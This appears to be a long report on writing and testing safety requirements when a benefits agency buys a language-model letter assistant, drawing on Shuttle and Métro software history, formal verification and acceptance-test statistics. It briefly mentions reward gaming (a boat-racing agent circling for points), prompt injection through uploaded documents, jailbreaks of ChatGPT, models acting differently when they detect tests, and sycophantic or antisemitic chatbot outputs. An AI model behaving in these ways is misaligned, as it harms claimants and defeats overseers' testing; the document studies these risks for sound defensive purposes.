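### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The best-known case of specifying first is the Space Shuttle's flight software. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, NASA and its contractors agreed in great detail what the code had to do, how, and under what conditions before anyone wrote any of it. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that the main onboard program had about 420,000 lines and that about 275 people supported it. A 1993 National Research Council review put the cost of developing and checking the flight software at about $100 million a year, which works out at nearly $240 per line per year.

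The money bought very good software. *Space Shuttle GPCF* (Ogletree, 2001) reports an average of fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand changed lines over the previous five years, and no critical error discovered in flight. Ogletree worked for the contractor that maintained the program, but other accounts also describe the quality as exceptional.

The Space Shuttle's flight software contained errors that could have killed astronauts. Orr (2015) draws on his years of work on the program to list them in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*. When Challenger was lost in January 1986, for unrelated reasons, the software still contained over 300 errors that engineers would find during the next 25 years. One could have cut off fuel to the steering jets during certain aborted launches, and 24 missions had flown with it. NASA's estimate of the risk that a software error would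 destroy the vehicle and crew during ascent fell from 1 in 600 on the first flight to 1 in 4,400 on one of the last. Both the original specification and decades of finding and repairing errors contributed to that improvement.

The specification also kept changing. NASA and its contractors made over 2,000 changes to the requirements between 1975 and the first flight in 1981, or about six a week. A control board ranked the proposed changes, engineers estimated the effort and risks, and programmers could not change the code without changing the specification to match. The article in Communications of the ACM argues that expected change is a reason to put more work into requirements at the start, because a team can only manage changes to requirements it has already written down.

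This care took a long time. A typical release took 36 months, according to Ogletree: nine for the requirements, ten for development, eight for verification and nine for preparing the software for particular missions. Several releases overlapped, so NASA received a new one about once a year. A typical release affected only 2% to 3% of the code. In the same 36 months, the benefits agency will receive six replacement models, and each may differ from its predecessor in every weight.

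### The control software of Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since October 1998. Engineers developed its safety-critical software with the B method, which starts from a specification written in logic and set theory. Engineers using this method refine the specification in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into code, and prove at each step that the new version still satisfies the earlier one. Such software has to ensure, for example, that two trains never occupy the same section of track and that a train brakes if it is going too fast.

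*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project produced over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. After the proof was complete, nobody detected a bug in testing or in more than twenty years of service. The paper comes from ClearSy, which supplies tools for the method and has an interest in its reputation. But the method has spread well beyond one line. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) notes that Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other metros, including line 4 in Paris. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that European railway standards recommend formal methods for critical functions. It also cites a projection from one project that their benefits would be about five times their costs.

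The work is laborious. A typical program for an automatic train pilot generates 23,000 statements that must be proved. Software proves 83% of them automatically and leaves about 3,900 that need an engineer's help.

A proof of this kind shows only that the code matches the specification, which may itself be wrong. Lecomte and colleagues say that using a formal method is not enough to demonstrate safety, because engineers must also consider how the hardware can fail and write a sound specification for the whole system.

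### What the two projects had in common

Both systems worked in surroundings that engineers could measure and simulate. A metro operator knows the slope of every stretch of track and can calculate a train's stopping distance. Shuttle engineers ran the software through simulated missions on real flight computers. Even so, a study cited by the National Research Council found that rare conditions were the leading cause of software problems late in testing. Letters and bank statements from the public are much harder to list than track slopes.

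In both projects, the software changed only when an authorised person changed it. An agency that uses a model running on the developer's computers cannot assume the same of that model.

The specification could change too, and both groups had an orderly way to check the result. Track data for a new metro line changes constantly during construction. According to Lecomte and colleagues, people once spent more than six months checking 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules by hand. Once engineers had written the rules in the B language, a computer could repeat the check in minutes. Fast re-checking makes a detailed specification much more practical, since the buyer can correct it without repeating the checks by hand.

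Both projects also had a buyer who understood the work. NASA controlled the requirements, kept the software contracts separate from the hardware contract and built its own test facility. The Paris transport operator, RATP, promoted the B method and required its supplier to use it. An agency that hires a consultant to write a 300-page document and then loses touch with him no longer has the expertise behind it.

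Finally, these projects had ways to limit the damage when the software failed. A train can brake, and the Shuttle had a backup flight system. In orbit, the astronauts or Mission Control could also usually recover from a software problem by hand. Backups need checking as well, though. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) recounts that about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch, a bug prevented the crew from starting the backup system, and NASA had to postpone the flight.

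### Too much, too little or always moving

The FBI's Virtual Case File was meant to replace an ageing system for managing investigations. The bureau abandoned it in 2005 after spending about $170 million. In an audit that year, the Justice Department's Inspector General listed poorly defined and slowly evolving design requirements among the main causes. The audit also criticised the contract for setting no firm completion milestones and no penalties for missing them. The bureau had first planned to put a web interface on its old applications, but after the attacks of September 2001 it decided to replace the main one.

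The FBI's Virtual Case File project had a requirements document of more than 800 pages. Harry Goldstein reports in *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* (2005), an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that it even specified where buttons went on a screen, though the FBI had not yet settled what the system was for. After the FBI rejected the delivered software, an arbitrator attributed 19 of the 59 disputed points to changes in the FBI's requirements and the other 40 to the contractor's errors. The document helped him divide the blame, but the FBI still had no usable system.

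HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, had too little specification at the start. The Government Accountability Office (2014), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the responsible agency had ordered the work while important technical requirements were still unknown. The agency agreed to reimburse the contractor's costs, much as Bajari and Tadelis would recommend for an incomplete design. But a flexible contract needs a buyer who supervises changes, and the agency's oversight was weak while requirements kept changing. The cost of building the main online marketplace rose from $56 million to more than $209 million in about two and a half years, and many people could not use the site when it opened in October 2013.

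The Shuttle provides an example of a wrong requirement. In May 1992, the crew of Endeavour was trying to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite when the routine that calculated the engine firings failed to produce an answer, because it was comparing very precise numbers with limits held at a lower precision. Staff on the ground found a way round the problem, and the mission went ahead. The National Research Council traced the fault to erroneous requirements. In their inspections, the contractors generally checked whether the code matched its requirements, not whether the requirements were correct, so adding more requirements of the same kind would not have helped.

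The same organisation also specified too much. In 1999, NASA approved a new filter for hazardous commands that satellite owners and other customers would send from laptops aboard the Shuttle. The requirements allowed for 31 laptops, although Ogletree thought the first customer would probably bring one. Reviewers had kept adding features for four months before approval, and two displays that had shared a function ended up working differently. The team delivered two months late. The product met its requirements but was, in Ogletree's words, "inconsistent and, occasionally, incoherent".

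Ogletree's team had years of practice with small changes but struggled with this one because it was unusually large. The agency should expect replacement models to resemble the filter more than the routine updates.

### How US defence software policy changed

The US Department of Defense spent decades moving away from completing the documents before building the software. Its 1988 software standard, DOD-STD-2167A, organised development around a long series of formal documents. A Defense Science Board task force under the computer scientist Frederick Brooks had already criticised specifying a whole system before building it. The replacement standard of 1994, MIL-STD-498, better accommodated building software in stages.

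The department went further in October 2020 with Instruction 5000.87, which set up a separate route for buying software. A programme on this route starts from a brief statement of needs, must show software fit for operational use within a year of first committing funds, and then delivers improvements at least annually. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense made this the preferred route for software.

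This approach kept requirements but moved much of their detail from before the contract to before each release. The Shuttle programme had also built its software in increments. The approach suits a system whose first version can fail without serious harm. A poor early version of a stock-ordering program makes spare parts arrive late, but a poor early version of the letter assistant may lose claimants money, unless the agency first runs it on closed cases and sends nobody the results.

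### A checklist

The table applies the lessons to two systems the benefits agency might buy. One is an image classifier that sorts scanned documents into twelve types, such as payslips and medical certificates. It runs on the agency's own server, and nobody changes its weights. The other is the language model behind the letters, which the developer hosts and can update or withdraw.

| Condition | Frozen image classifier | Hosted language model |
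|---|---|---|
| The buyer can describe and reproduce the situations the system will meet | Mostly: the scanners and common forms are known, but employers redesign payslips | No: files contain free text and unusual combinations of facts |
| The system changes only with the buyer's approval | Yes | No: the developer controls the weights |
| People can say exactly what a correct output is | Yes, for nearly every document | Partly: they can check dates and sums, but may disagree about tone |
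| The buyer can re-check everything cheaply after a change | Yes, with a labelled set of scans | Partly: people must judge many of the letters |
| The old version can stay in service until the new one passes | Yes | Only if the developer gives enough notice |
| The buyer has staff who can correct the specification | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency, and needs more skill |
| Something limits the harm when the system fails | Yes, if clerks see doubtful scans | Yes, if caseworkers really read the drafts |

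The classifier nearly meets the conditions under which full specification worked. The agency can list the twelve types, set a maximum error rate for each, fix the scanner settings and require the system to send doubtful scans to a clerk. It has to rely on samples rather than a proof like line 14's, because nobody has written a logical definition of what a payslip looks like. It should also plan to revise the requirements when the documents change.

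For the language model, the answers differ between parts of the system. The integrator controls the ordinary software around the model, and the agency can specify that software almost as strictly as NASA did. It can specify which files the assistant may open, what the assistant records, and that no letter goes out until a caseworker approves it. The agency cannot list every correct letter, but it can set limits on errors in the letters and say how the parties will respond to a new model.

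Some of the answers depend on how the agency buys the system. An integrator that has its own copy of an open-weight model can keep the old version in service while the agency tests the next one. But the files would be just as varied, and people would still have to judge the letters.

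## Writing safety requirements that can be tested

The agency now has to turn its concerns into requirements that an integrator can agree to and someone else can check. It can address the same concern with different kinds of requirements. To prevent wrong refusals, for instance, the agency could dictate part of the design, set a maximum error rate, forbid the error, prescribe how the integrator must work, or set a goal and make the integrator argue that the system meets it.

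### Five forms of requirement

A requirement that fixes a design feature might read: "Ordinary program code, not the model, shall work out whether the claimant passes the income test." An engineer can check this by reading the code, without sampling any letters. But the integrator could comply and still let the model contradict the result in the letter. The clause fits every new model as long as the system keeps roughly the same structure, but it may make no sense after a redesign. It also shifts some of the blame to the agency, because if the design proves unsafe, the integrator can answer that it built what the agency ordered.

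A requirement can set a measured threshold, such as "At most two of 1,000 test drafts shall wrongly tell a claimant that she fails a test." The agency then counts errors and leaves the design to the integrator. The integrator can pass by tuning the system to files like those in the test, or by making every draft so vague that it tells claimants nothing. The threshold remains useful when the model changes, because the agency can repeat the test on the new one. It is much less useful after a recession, because the old test files no longer resemble those of new claimants.

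A prohibition sets no numerical threshold: "No draft shall tell a claimant that she fails a test which her file shows she meets." Testers can prove a breach with one bad letter, but they cannot prove compliance however many good letters they find. The wording still applies when the model, the staff or even the eligibility rules change. However, an assistant could comply by never mentioning the tests, which would make it useless. The more awkward problem is that a language model will almost certainly break the rule at some point in three years, and both parties know this when they sign. Unless the contract specifies what happens after a single breach, the agency will probably either ignore breaches or use one as a pretext when it wants to leave for other reasons.

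The agency can also require the vendor to follow a process: "Before a new model drafts any letter, two experienced benefits officers shall read 200 of its drafts and record every error." An auditor checks the records. The officers could rush through the drafts in an afternoon and still comply, and the clause doesn't require anyone to correct the errors they find. But a process duty still applies after nearly every change, because it prescribes a way to look for problems and doesn't depend on anyone having listed them.

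Finally, the agency can set a general goal and require an argument that the system meets it: "The integrator shall show, in a written argument that the agency accepts, that the letters do not lead eligible people to give up their claims." Engineers call such an argument a safety case. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. A reviewer checks it by challenging its weakest step. The goal still applies after any change to the system, but the argument may no longer hold, since a new model can invalidate the test results it relies on. A firm with good writers can also make a persuasive case for a poor system, so the agency needs a reviewer who knows enough to dispute the argument.

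Most contracts will need several forms of requirement, and these can conflict. If two drafts in a test of 1,000 wrongly refuse a claimant, the system meets the threshold but breaks the prohibition twice. The contract should specify which clause determines acceptance and which determines who compensates the two claimants.

### Two aims in all five forms

The table rewrites two of the agency's aims.

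| Form | "Does not disclose claimants' data" | "Does not give harmful advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed design feature | The assistant shall use a database account that can open only the file of the claimant whose letter it is drafting. | Program code, not the model, shall insert the appeal deadline and the agency's helpline number into every letter. |
| Measured threshold | The agency shall plant invented account numbers in 1,000 test files. No test draft shall contain a number from another claimant's file. | Three benefits advisers shall read 1,000 test drafts. A draft fails if two of them judge its advice harmful. No more than two drafts shall fail. |
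| Prohibition | No draft shall contain personal data about anyone but the claimant, unless her own file contains the data and the decision depends on them. | No draft shall advise a claimant to do something that leaves her worse off than she would have been without the advice. |
| Process | Each month the integrator shall compare the access log with the list of letters and report any file that the assistant opened without a letter to write. | Each month an advice charity shall read 100 drafts, and the integrator shall answer each of its concerns in writing. |
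| Goal with safety argument | The integrator shall show, by a written argument with evidence, that nobody can use the assistant to obtain a claimant's data without authority. | The integrator shall show, by a written argument with evidence, that claimants who follow the letters' advice do at least as well as those whom caseworkers advise. |

The clauses on data are much easier to check. The clause on the restricted database account is the best of them, because the database enforces the limit whatever the model writes. The limit applies to all seven models, even when a model has followed an instruction hidden in an uploaded document.

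*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar pair of examples: a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials is easy to specify, while a chatbot that never gives "harmful" advice is hard to specify. The chatbot requirement is harder partly because it concerns the effects of a system's output, not just the output itself. An auditor can check a letter against the files for someone else's account number, but whether advice does harm depends on facts that are in neither the advice nor the files.

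Suppose two claimants each get a letter advising them to wait for their next payslip before applying again. The delay doesn't harm the first, but the second has rent arrears that her file doesn't mention, and she loses her flat because of the delay. The two files and the two letters could be identical, so an adviser who reads the drafts cannot tell which one is harmful. The threshold in the table therefore measures advisers' opinions of drafts, which may be worth having, but it doesn't measure harm.

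People also disagree about what counts as harm. A letter that persuades a claimant to declare forgotten earnings may cost her this month's benefit but save her from a fraud charge. Dalrymple and colleagues consider instead a rule that the AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably identify the beliefs of an opaque model.

Even the data aim is not fully specified. The claimant's own file may contain the address of a former partner who is hiding from her. If the integrator trained the model further on old letters, the weights may hold fragments of other people's cases, and restricting the database account would not protect them. The developer's computers receive the text of every file they process. The agency can add a clause for each of these risks, about as checkable as the other clauses, but only if someone thinks of the risk first.

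For advice, the agency's best option is to separate out the parts that resemble the data aim. A deadline, an amount or a telephone number is either right or wrong, and program code can insert it. The rest of the advice calls for judgement, so the agency has to rely more on human readers and on a safety argument.

### What law and custom add

Human caseworkers manage without a definition of harmful advice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer an explanation of how caseworkers do this and why an AI system may not. In one common kind of training, a reward function scores the system's behavior, and the system learns to do what scores well. The designers get the scores right for the situations they considered but often wrong for the rest. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to spin in circles around targets that earned points, without ever finishing the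 race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. Both have gaps for much the same reasons, though a reward function may also leave out an aim because nobody knows how to train a system to pursue it. The researchers conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Their main example is a worker who earns a fee for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks round it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because otherwise she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking things ignores the vase.

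A rule such as "leave everything else undisturbed" would not fix this, because the boxes might hold urgent medical equipment, and then nobody would mind about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a given setting. Researchers now call this ability normative competence, and *Reading the Room* (2026) is about it.

The argument concerns training an AI, and only some of it applies to buying one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that outside penalties would transfer easily to an AI, but the agency's contract is with a firm, the integrator, which can lose a lawsuit or its next customer. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes how the law of agency, which covers people who act on another's behalf, deals with vague instructions. That law implies whatever authority the agent would reasonably have and penalises misbehaviour, so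 in this respect a buyer is better placed than a designer.

The model writes the letters, not the integrator's staff. An engineer who saw a risk that the requirements didn't mention would avoid it. The model has only its training and its system prompt to go by, and it may cause the same harm in hundreds of letters before anyone notices. The integrator may then be legally required to pay.

Telling the model to "be fair" does not supply the missing customs either. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), existing guidance on how an AI system should interpret a principle like "uphold fairness" consists of a few short scenarios, whereas law has a large stock of cases and institutions for applying general rules. The agency's unwritten practices are missing too. For example, a good caseworker who sees that an appeal deadline falls on Friday will mention it, even if no manual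 tells her to. The agency should ask its caseworkers what they do unprompted and write the answers into the requirements. This seems obvious to me, but a purchasing team that copies the specification from the official manual will leave these practices out.

Lessons about incentives apply more directly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on research about jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A repair shop that pays mechanics for completed repairs encourages them to invent faults. Similarly, an integrator offered a bonus for few wrong refusals may produce letters that never clearly refuse anyone. That research supports weakening the reward for the measurable task, and sometimes removing it. The agency could make the threshold a condition of acceptance and pay nothing extra for beating it.

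Giving the integrator a stake in the overall result, another idea from economics, could easily backfire for the agency. If the agency cut the integrator's fee whenever a claimant won an appeal, the integrator would profit from letters that discouraged appeals.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Thresholds have another weakness, even when nobody games them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind as the training data that the developer set aside for testing. These models may behave very differently on other data, and the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

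To show this, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

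They found the same pattern in systems closer to practical use. Ten models for detecting eye disease were identical except for random starting values in the last stage of training, yet their performance varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on images from familiar types. In genetics, 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied much more on other participants.

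Any model may do worse on unfamiliar data, but models with the same test score did worse by different amounts, which matters for a contract. Two successive models could each make two errors on the agency's 1,000 old files, yet only one of them might be able to handle files from self-employed people.

These experiments used models from 2020, and they don't show how large the effect is in current language models. More recent work suggests a similar problem, but with less measurement. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* also describes training objectives as underspecified. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a method that trains a model to follow a list of written principles, and suggests that the same principles may produce significantly different behaviour when developers start from different base models. An agency should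 therefore be wary of an integrator who says that nothing has changed because the system prompt is the same.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not, and they describe three kinds that would work well as contract clauses. The agency could set a separate error limit for each group of claimants, such as people with two employers, so that good results for other groups cannot hide bad ones. It could test on files that differ from the usual ones, for instance with many more self-employed people. Or it could change one irrelevant detail in a file, such as the claimant's name, and require the same decision in the letter. Stress tests still cover only the differences that somebody thought to test.

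### Proof instead of testing

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone will never be good enough for dangerous AI systems, and they propose an alternative called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modeled world, or at least a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

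For the agency's aim of protecting claimants' data, the world model could cover the database, its accounts and every request that the assistant can send. The specification would require that no sequence of requests returns a record from another claimant's file. A proof would cover every sequence, including ones that no tester would try, and would not depend on how the language model works internally.

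There is a good case for this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Engineers have proved useful properties of software, as on Métro line 14. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Ammann acknowledges that proof methods have scaled poorly to larger systems, and the programme aims to have AI do much of the work. As proofs become easier to produce, she expects trust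 to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

The programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, but it has since changed its targets. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director at the time named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. He attributed the change to unexpectedly fast AI progress, which made specialised AI research less worthwhile for the programme, and not to any failure of the method. Still, a firewall is much closer to the agency's data aim than to its advice aim.

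Critics of guaranteed safe AI object mainly to the world model. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that engineers on the Perseverance rover used a verification tool to rule out certain failures from bugs in the landing software, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of a Mars mission's risk of failure. For a chatbot, he says, it isn't even clear whose minds the model would have to include, since nobody knows who will read an answer or what they will do with it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes Hatfield-Dodds's and Dickson's critiques as the two most substantive.

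Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. By their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the proof guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over a thousand steps, though the true probability may be much higher.

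I find the objection strong against a proof that letters do no harm, but weak against a proof about database access, where the relevant world is small and people built most of it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale whose top level "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Hand-written rules for limited properties are four levels lower, and those are what a buyer can ask for now. Better world models may extend the range of properties a buyer can ask for. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that a system learns from experience and that engineers can still analyse formally, and it cites work in which researchers could measure the error of such models. This is still a research agenda, and an integrator cannot deliver such a model with a letter assistant today.

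### Hazards that nobody has listed

Carmakers have had to plan for dangers that their specifications missed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken. A sensor may work as designed and still fail to recognise what is ahead, or a driver may think that an automated function is on when it is off. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 instead includes an insufficient specification among the causes of hazards, so a supplier that follows it has to do more than comply with the specification.

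The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known scenarios and for evaluating the remaining risk from unknown ones. The 2022 edition added a clause on what to do once the vehicle is in use, when monitoring may reveal hazards that the tests missed. The agency could adapt this as a process duty: "Each month the integrator shall report every kind of harmful letter that no existing test would have caught, and shall propose a test for it."

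To find harm that never led to an appeal, the agency would have to contact some of the people who were refused and did nothing. It would also have to deal with attacks separately, because ISO excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use and covers vehicle security in another standard.

ISO describes the standard as providing "a general argument framework", which makes it similar to a safety case. The standard's aim is the absence of unreasonable risk, so someone has to decide what is reasonable and whether the evidence is good enough. The agency's contract should name a reviewer, not paid by the integrator, to make those decisions.

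Suppose the integrator argues that the model gives harmful advice in one draft in 100, that a second model misses a tenth of the harmful drafts, and that caseworkers miss a tenth of what remains. Multiplying these rates gives one harmful letter in 10,000, which is correct only if the caseworkers' mistakes are independent of the second model's. If caseworkers have learned to read closely only the drafts that the second model flags, they will miss nearly everything it misses, and the rate will be about one in 1,000. An agency that sends 50,000 letters a year would then send about 50 harmful letters instead of five. The reviewer should ask the integrator to measure how carefully caseworkers read unflagged drafts, and the contract should require a new argument if that changes.

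## Testing at acceptance and again after each change

The agency's requirement allows two wrong refusals in 1,000 drafts, and its acceptance test uses 1,000 old files. Suppose the first model makes exactly two errors and passes. It could still exceed the limit in the long run, because a model can pass a test this small by chance. A model that averages four errors per 1,000 drafts, twice the limit, would pass about 24% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two errors in 1,000 drafts rule out only long-run error rates above about 6.3 in 1,000.

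### How many drafts a test needs

If a test of *n* drafts turns up no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This assumes that each draft has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* drafts are right is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. If the error rate were higher than 3/*n*, at least 95% of such tests would turn up an error.

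Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean drafts, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Errors during the test raise the number:

| Limit to support | Drafts needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 3,150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

A test that allows no errors is the shortest, but good models often fail it. If the limit is 1 error in 1,000 drafts, a model with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 makes a third of the errors allowed, yet it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a 3,000-draft test. If the test has 6,300 drafts and allows two errors, the same model has a 35% chance of failing. The integrator will probably want the longer test, so the contract should specify who pays for the extra reading.

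The parties also have to fix the length of the test beforehand. Suppose they agree on 3,000 drafts, one error turns up, and the integrator proposes to continue to 4,750. A model exactly at the limit would pass a test run this way 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Repeating a failed test on the same files after a small change to the system prompt is worse, since the integrator has by then seen which files cause errors.

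To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for all seven models, the agency needs about 21,000 clean drafts across the acceptance test and six re-tests. At five minutes a draft, reading them would take 1,750 hours, or about a year's work for one person. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 210,000 drafts, more than the 150,000 letters that an agency sending 50,000 a year would send during the contract. Even 21,000 clean drafts don't give 95% confidence in all seven models at once. If every model were just over the limit, there would be a 30% chance that at least one passed. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 4,900 clean drafts per model.

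Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that standard statistical methods would need impractically large amounts of testing for such software. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, for instance, would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They found that models which extrapolate from the rate at which engineers repair bugs also require too much testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that suppliers of the most critical software usually provide no rigorous demonstration that it meets its targets. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes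 that IEC 61508, a later international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

The agency's limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest by comparison, and testing can support it, but it still permits 150 wrong refusals in 150,000 drafts. For a much stricter limit, the agency has to rely on caseworkers who read the drafts or on program code that compares each refusal with the file.

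### What the calculation takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the test files resemble the ones the assistant will meet. Suppose 3,000 old files include almost nobody who is self-employed, and the model passes without an error. After a recession, self-employed people make up a tenth of claimants, and the model wrongly refuses 2% of them. The overall error rate is then at least 2 in 1,000, twice what the test seemed to support, even though everyone ran the test honestly. A separate limit for each group would catch this, but each group would need its own 3,000 files, so testing five groups at 1 in 1,000 would require 15,000 error-free drafts per model.

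The drafts must also be independent. An integrator could run 300 files ten times each and report 3,000 drafts. If the model misreads a particular kind of file, it will tend to do so on every run, so the extra runs add little evidence.

Readers also have to recognise the errors. If they miss one wrong refusal in five, 3,000 apparently clean drafts support a limit of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. For vaguer faults, agreement between readers can be poor. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants graded chatbot conversations for behaviour such as flattery and the reinforcement of delusions, and the correlation between their grades for individual behaviours was only 0.41. Each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5, which graded the same conversations, so an automatic grader may be a reasonable way to save money. The agency should first check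 it on drafts with known errors.

The agency should also test the system its staff actually use. Developers offer many models both in a chat product and through an API, an interface that lets other programs call the model. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o both ways with the same 14 opening scenarios. It showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat product. An integrator that tests the model without the delivered system prompt and filters may therefore get results that don't apply to the assistant. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which is a reason to make test files look exactly like live ones.

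### Evidence that hosted models change

The best-known early evidence, now mainly of historical interest, is a 2023 study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported large changes on several tasks, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these were explicitly different versions. The comparison therefore showed that an update can alter behaviour a good deal, but not that a supposedly fixed version had changed, although many people took it as proof that models change silently.

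Developers have withdrawn some updates because they were harmful. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began removing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison notes, in a post of the same title, that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since launch, all under one product name. An integrator that called a dated version through the API would probably have avoided the April update.

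A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X interacted with the chatbot Grok while it had a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages. The agency has as much reason to re-test after the integrator edits the system prompt as after a switch to a new model.

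Faults in the developer's computers can have similar effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The 2025 study measured how often hosted models change by monitoring 189 endpoints, each an address where one provider serves one model. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. They flagged a change when the average probabilities shifted sharply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, so published weights give a buyer little stability if someone else hosts them.

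The researchers observed OpenAI's 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and found no suspected changes. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The other results also call for some caution, because no provider confirmed a change. Two said they couldn't share details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

The 2026 study found changes at 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. It used a different method and different endpoints, and 23 days is a short time, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes are becoming more frequent. Together AI's public changelog corroborated one of the eight changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

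These methods detect a change but not whether it matters to a claimant. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured behaviour directly.

In September 2025, Facchini asked a pinned, dated version of GPT-4.1 to make 5,400 investment decisions about an invented startup, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. Facchini repeated the test with the same prompts a year later. The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant under the strictest statistical correction. A further run five weeks later showed no detectable difference. Facchini did not record which version OpenAI reported serving in the 2025 run. This is moderate evidence, from one model and one task, that a pinned version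 can drift within a year.

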